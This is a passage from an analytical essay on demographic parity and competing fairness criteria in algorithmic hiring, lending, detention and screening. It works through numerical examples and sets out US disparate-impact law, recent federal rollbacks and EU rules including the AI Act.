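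Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally deserves rescue, so parity is fairer here. They consider this example less robust than the medical one and recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. An even split of the flights would save 121 people, three times as many as full parity, so the example supports giving parity some weight but not enforcing it strictly. They conclude that one must ask how a decision distributes benefits and harms, as well as what caused the difference between the groups.

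### When base rates differ

Someone who wants both parity and equalised odds can have them only in special cases. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its qualified members that a system selects, and f the share of its unqualified members that the system selects. The group's selection rate is

q = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Equalised odds requires t and f to be the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's then gives

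parity gap = |p₁ − p₀| × |t − f|

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues proved this result in January 2026 and illustrated it with mortgage applications from 2,000 young workers and 6,000 experienced ones. Ten per cent of the young workers and 33 per cent of the experienced ones would repay on time. The table shows three of the rules they considered, with the figure for young workers first.

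| Rule | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Equalised odds | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 34% and 43% |
| Parity with equal opportunity | 70% and 70% | 26% and 10% | 30% and 30% |

The last rule satisfies both parity and equal opportunity, but it requires the bank to select far more young workers who will not repay. Only 140 of the 600 young workers it selects repay on time, or 23 per cent, compared with 78 per cent of the experienced ones. Such a poor repayment record can start a self-fulfilling prophecy.

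If the bank avoided those bad risks, it would break equal opportunity instead. The same happens in hiring. In the earlier example, with 80 strong candidates in S and 480 outside it, the employer could keep parity while interviewing only strong candidates. But a strong candidate would then have a 50 per cent chance of an interview in S and a 33 per cent chance outside it. To equalise those chances and keep parity, the employer would have to replace about 13 of the 40 strong candidates it interviews from S with weak candidates from S.

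The conflict is mild when base rates are close. If they differ by 5 percentage points, and a system satisfies equalised odds by selecting 80 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people in each group, the groups' selection rates differ by only 3.5 points. Giving up parity doesn't end such conflicts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recounts how the controversy over the COMPAS risk tool led researchers to prove that other group criteria are also incompatible with one another.

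### Correcting the data can leave a gap

Even under the assumption that "we're all equal", a model may not show parity after its developers remove the bias from the data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove this in *How to be fair?* for cases where the bias lies in which people are missing from the data.

Suppose S contains 100 people with a relevant degree, 80 of them strong, and 100 without one, 20 of them strong. The proportions outside S are the same. Suppose also that half the strong members of S never apply, perhaps because they expect unfair treatment. The employer's data will contain 60 graduates and 90 non-graduates from S. A fully corrected model would give graduates an 80 per cent chance of being strong and non-graduates a 20 per cent chance, which are the true figures for S as a whole. But its average prediction for the 150 people in the data would be 44 per cent, compared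 with 50 per cent outside S.

The gap remains because most of the missing people were graduates. Forcing the averages to match would move the model away from the true figures. Favier and colleagues show that when missing data make only one group look worse, some gap must remain unless the applicants' other characteristics give no information about who is strong. They assume that a person's chance of being missing depends only on the person's group and whether the person is strong.

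A defender of parity can correctly reply that the gap would disappear if the auditor tested the model on all 200 people in S. But developers often have no data on the missing people.

### An advertisement, a detention and a screening programme

Parity is easiest to defend when deciding who sees a job advertisement. Suppose members of S click on engineering jobs less often than other people do. Someone who trusts the clicks would show the advertisement to the people most likely to apply and accept that a smaller share of S would see it. Someone who thinks the groups are equally interested, or that stereotypes have discouraged S, would choose parity. Under parity the advertiser pays for some wasted views, but seeing an advertisement harms almost nobody, and the employer can still assess merit when people apply. If the job requires a licence, people with either view could reasonably agree to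 compare only those who have one.

Parity is much harder to defend in pretrial detention. Someone who trusts the arrest records would apply the same risk cut-off to everyone, or try to equalise error rates. Bargh and colleagues give judicial decisions as an example where parity is not relevant if the law requires only equal error rates. A defender of parity could answer that heavy policing makes one group's risk look higher than it is, or that poverty and discrimination have unjustly raised the risk itself. But a court could reach parity by jailing low-risk defendants from the other group, who would have a strong complaint. Releasing dangerous defendants instead would shift the harm to their victims, who may not have caused the injustice.

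The better response to unequal detention rates is to investigate them. A court facing a gap like the one in Broward County should ask whether its arrest records are reliable and whether supervision could replace jail for some defendants. Equalised odds would not prompt the court to question the arrest records, because the criterion treats them as correct.

Suppose a clinic is screening for a disease that affects 4 per cent of the 10,000 people in S and 1 per cent of the 40,000 others, which makes 400 patients in each group. The clinic has 5,000 scans and cannot tell who is at risk within a group. If it scans only members of S, it will find about 200 patients. If it scans a tenth of each group, as parity requires, it will find about 80. Someone who wants to meet the greatest need would scan only S, and parity looks like a serious mistake.

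But this case is closer to the flood than to the congenital disorder, because the clinic can't identify the patients in advance. If it scans only S, the 400 patients outside S have no chance of a diagnosis. Equal opportunity would give every patient the same chance, which here requires scanning the same share of each group, as parity does. A compromise of 4,000 scans for S and 1,000 for the others would find about 170 patients. If the clinic could measure individual risk, it could offer scans to high-risk people in both groups and would have less reason to consider parity.

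The clinic should also check how it measured the disease. Favier and colleagues describe a US health-care algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. If one group is sicker than its records suggest, even parity may give it too little care, so the clinic should question equal treatment rates too.

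### Target, constraint or alarm

An organisation that treats parity as a target tries to make the gap as small as possible. This is the riskiest use, because the easiest way to close the gap may do nothing for the people it was meant to help. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to this, even when a developer uses them as constraints.

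When parity is a constraint with a tolerance, the organisation can pursue its own goal within that limit. The employer might look for the strongest candidates while keeping the impact ratio at 0.8 or above. This leaves room for real differences between groups, but an employer that undervalues S will let the ratio fall to 0.8. A constraint can also hurt people within the groups it covers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

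When parity is used as an alarm, a large gap starts an inquiry but doesn't oblige anyone to change a decision. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests checking first whether someone deliberately used proxies to exclude a group, and then whether the selection criteria serve the employer's stated purpose. The inquiry can also examine the records and the causes of any real difference. It may find that the gap is justified, as when a clinic treats a disease more often in the group that has more of it. However, if employers know that only a ratio below 0.8 leads to questions, they may manage the ratio as they would under a constraint.

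The three failures that Dwork and colleagues describe all occur while parity holds, and they count most against using parity as a target. An employer rewarded only for a small gap has no reason to find the strong members of S, hold genuine interviews or consider every part of the group. When parity is a constraint instead, the employer still wants good recruits, which gives some protection against careless selection. But wanting good recruits doesn't help an employer that misunderstands S or stop one willing to lose money to discredit the group, and it can make subset targeting worse, as in the HIV and AIDS example.

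The failures do not weaken the case for investigating a large gap. But an organisation that uses parity to decide when to investigate could miss unfair treatment when the gap is small, so it should also examine some decisions that pass the parity test.

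## What the law requires, permits and forbids

US employment law treats unequal selection rates as a warning sign. A gap isn't illegal in itself, but a large one can oblige an employer to justify the practice that caused it. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Workers can bring two kinds of claim under it. In a disparate treatment claim, a worker argues that the employer treated people differently because of one of these characteristics. In a disparate impact claim, the worker argues that a neutral practice disproportionately harmed one group and that the job didn't require it.

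### How a gap becomes a claim

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the company had openly kept black workers at a North Carolina power station in its labour department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of black men.

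The lower courts in *Griggs* found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. White employees who had met neither requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court added, however, that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins. *Griggs* did not require parity, since an employer could keep a test with unequal pass rates if it measured ability to do the job.

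Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks how agencies have applied the doctrine, describes three steps in a claim. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

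The four-fifths rule applies at the first step. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies issued guidelines for employers that treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

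In the previous section, the employer's test marked 60 of the 200 people in S and 400 of the 800 others as strong. These rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under the guidelines, the employer would therefore have to validate the test, for example by showing that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. The employer should also look for an equally valid test with less impact.

### *Connecticut v. Teal*

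In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether an employer whose final promotions are racially balanced can still be liable for a test that disproportionately excludes black candidates. Winnie Teal and three other black women had worked as provisional supervisors at a Connecticut welfare agency for almost two years. To keep their posts, they had to pass a written test, which the state gave to 329 candidates in December 1978. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of a 6.7-point gap between the average scores of black and white candidates. All four women failed and sued.

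About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 black and 35 white candidates from the list of people who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| Stage | 48 black candidates | 259 white candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
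| Passed the test | 54% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.7 |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. Most federal courts that had considered such a defence had accepted it, according to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990). The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual", and that an employer that excludes some black candidates with an unjustified test is not excused by treating others well. The case went back to the lower courts, where the state could still avoid liability by proving that the test measured skills the job needed.

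Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that Title VII aims to protect individuals but said that disparate impact is a way of proving discrimination through group figures. He argued that workers who rely on their group's pass rate should not be able to stop the employer from citing the group's promotion rate in its defense. He also warned that employers would adapt by making the test part of a single overall decision, where only the final rates could be challenged. Connecticut could then have promoted far fewer black candidates without liability, since six of the 46 promotions, rather than the actual 11, would have been enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

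*Teal* supports part of the critique by Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the employer in the running example interviews 40 of the 60 people in S who passed its test and 160 of the 400 people outside S who passed. Interview rates satisfy parity, but the 140 people in S who failed can still challenge the test. As subset targeting also shows, equal rates don't settle whether the employer treated those people fairly.

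The ruling covers less than the critique does, because a claim still has to start from unequal rates at some stage. The employer that preferred economists had equal interview rates, so the strong engineers it overlooked in S would have no gap on which to base a claim. *Teal* requires a test that disproportionately excludes one group to be job-related, but it doesn't require an employer to treat similar people alike.

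A worker would also struggle to use the employer's records to find some gaps between groups. The 1978 guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but not for every combination of the two. An employer that interviewed no women from S, but kept the totals for each race and each sex equal, could comply without calculating the interview rate for those women.

### What an employer may do about a gap

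The simplest way to equalise pass rates is to set a lower pass mark for S, but this has been illegal for employment tests since 1991. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make the test more accurate. An employer that discovers its test has missed 40 strong members of S may replace the test but not add points to their scores.

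That rules out several of the methods described earlier, at least for hiring in the United States. Where the score comes from a test, the ban plainly covers both Xu and Strohmer's adjusted scores and separate cut-offs, which Lipton and colleagues found lose less accuracy than hidden attempts at parity. A vendor might argue that a score calculated from a CV is not a "test", but this wouldn't help much, because the next paragraph of the statute makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment decision.

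An employer can break the law by throwing out a test's results. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam for firefighters, and white candidates passed at substantially higher rates (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. Frank Ricci, a white firefighter who had qualified for promotion, and others sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it had discarded the results for racial reasons without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable.

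The *Ricci* majority said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. But changing the rules after candidates know their results takes something away from particular people. An employer should therefore check a test for adverse impact in a trial run, before anyone's job depends on it. An employer that waits for the real results and then moves the pass mark for everybody, as Connecticut apparently did in *Teal*, would now run a much greater legal risk.

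Colleges face a separate limit under *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended the limited use of race in admissions that it had previously allowed. A college can no longer adjust SAT scores by race, as in the example from Binns, no matter how good its evidence is that disadvantage explains the difference in average scores.

"Fair affirmative action", the method of Dwork and colleagues, conflicts with all of these rules because it can give people in S a better chance than people outside S with the same score. If group membership means race or sex, an employer that did this would be committing disparate treatment. A lender would probably break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination against credit applicants, with a narrow exception for special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. The Texas policy that Dwork compared the method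 to is easier to defend legally, since it doesn't consider any applicant's race.

The law also conflicts with the broader aim of Dwork and colleagues, who wanted decision makers to be aware of group membership so that they could recognise talent that looks different in S. If S is a racial group, an employer that learns about this difference still may not recruit engineers from S and economists from elsewhere. It can stop preferring economists and give everyone the same work sample test, which would help the strong engineers in both groups. The law is less settled on software that uses group membership only during training. Such software applies one formula to every applicant, but its developers chose the formula for its effect on the groups.

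### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement. The order said that disparate-impact liability "undermines our national values", according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, an analysis by lawyers at Jenner & Block (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The Justice Department later removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The change took effect on 10 December 2025, without the usual period for public comment.

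This matters more than a change in enforcement policy normally would, because private individuals have been unable to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision of 2001, so only the government could act on it. The Transportation Department then made the same change on 10 June 2026 and the Labor Department at the start of July, according to HR Law Watch. The Education Department followed on 24 July with *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

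The most important development for employers was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it allows liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent". In the Office's view, disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account.

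Under this reading, the employer whose test passed 30 per cent of S and 50 per cent of everyone else would no longer have to prove that scores predict performance. The opinion lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that agencies should presume to be job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The Office answers that, given Duke Power's history, there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is plausible, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it.

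The opinion is better supported when it cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar test for voting rights. Under that ruling, unequal results create liability only where they support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could extend this test to employment but has not. As Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, the Office's opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, and it binds only the EEOC.

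The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported that the agency revoked its guidance on criminal records in October. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the 1978 Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

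The EEOC sent its withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review in October 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes this step as bringing the agency close to ending them. The EEOC appears not to have published a final version by early December. Withdrawal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but the ratio would still be useful as a measurement, and New York City's audit rule separately requires calculating it.

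A related plan could make gaps harder to find. The EEOC wants to end the annual reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers submit, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports don't contain selection rates, but they help outsiders see where a closer look might be worthwhile.

### Claims that remain

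Disparate impact is in the text of Title VII, so the administration cannot abolish it on its own. Hartz and colleagues write that it will remain unless Congress or the Supreme Court removes it. Workers can still sue their employers, and judges don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel.

The best-known case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue disparate-impact claims against Workday as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Age discrimination falls under a different statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion. Vendors therefore still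 face legal risk despite the federal retreat, even if courts eventually adopt the Office's reading of Title VII.

State and local laws also remain in force. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring decisions when its use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The Equal Rights Center brought its advertising case against Meta in a local court in Washington, DC.

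Unequal rates can also serve as evidence of disparate treatment. Hartz and colleagues expect the federal government to use statistics this way, and advise organisations to watch for evidence of discrimination against majority groups as well as minorities. In the running example, the employer interviews two-thirds of the people in S who pass its test but only 40 per cent of the others who pass. It would have to explain that difference, and parity at the final stage would not be a good explanation.

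### Does liability push employers towards quotas?

Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. The administration's main argument, made by the Office of Legal Counsel, is that if each gap can lead to a lawsuit, employers will watch the racial results of their hiring and adjust decisions to keep the numbers even. The government would then be indirectly causing discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise itself. The Supreme Court has raised the same concern. In 1989 it refused to let workers rely on raw workforce statistics, because quotas might become many employers' "only practicable option". In 2015 it accepted disparate impact in housing law, but warned against liability based solely on a statistical gap.

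The 1978 guidelines give employers a reason to manage their selection rates. An employer has to validate its tests only if they have an adverse impact, and the validation study is demanding. The Office counts 34 essential documentation requirements for a study that compares test scores with job performance. For a small employer, interviewing ten more members of S would cost far less than such a study.

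Defenders of disparate impact reply that a gap alone has never made an employer liable, since an employer can keep a test that works. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, says that the legal question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks this question is especially important for AI tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The National Women's Law Center (2026), in its reply to the Office's opinion, lists unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks and limits on commuting distance as other barriers that exclude people who could do the job. Few of these would look like deliberate discrimination, so a law that covered only probable intentional discrimination would miss many of them.

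The two sides disagree mainly about how much proof an employer should have to give when there is a gap. If the standard is very demanding, employers will find it easier to avoid gaps than to justify them, so the fear of quotas is reasonable. If any plausible justification is enough, an employer has little reason to check whether its test works. A middle position would still require employers to show that a test predicts performance, but would allow simpler studies.

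*Teal* weakens the quota argument in one respect. An employer that uses a separate pass-fail test gains little protection from balancing its final numbers, because the people who failed can still sue. It instead has a reason to change the test or, as New Haven did, discard the results. But Powell's warning still applies fully to software that combines everything into one score and one decision. Equal final rates may then be a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim, so an employer worried about lawsuits has a strong reason to seek them.

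No one has established how often employers respond in this way. The Office relies on court opinions, legal scholarship and the New Haven case, which show only that the incentive exists. Dwork and colleagues had a similar worry about firms that interview minority candidates only to raise their numbers, but they were concerned about the harm to S, while the Office is concerned mostly about the people passed over.

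### Europe

Indirect discrimination in European Union law closely resembles disparate impact. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Similar directives cover sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A complainant doesn't have to prove intent, and the directives set no numerical threshold like four-fifths.

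The word "necessary" makes the European defence much harder to establish than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. An employer would struggle to defend its test if a less harmful one were available. EU law still does not require parity, because an employer can justify a gap between groups.

The directives also allow "positive action" to make up for disadvantage, within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer weigh each candidate's circumstances. An algorithm that gives every low scorer in S a better chance by formula looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

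The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't prescribe parity or any other fairness measure, but it lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Without such data, a European developer may be unable to calculate selection rates for each group.

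Under the original text of the AI Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so developers should check the text in force before relying on either date. The rules on indirect discrimination already apply to employers that use such software.
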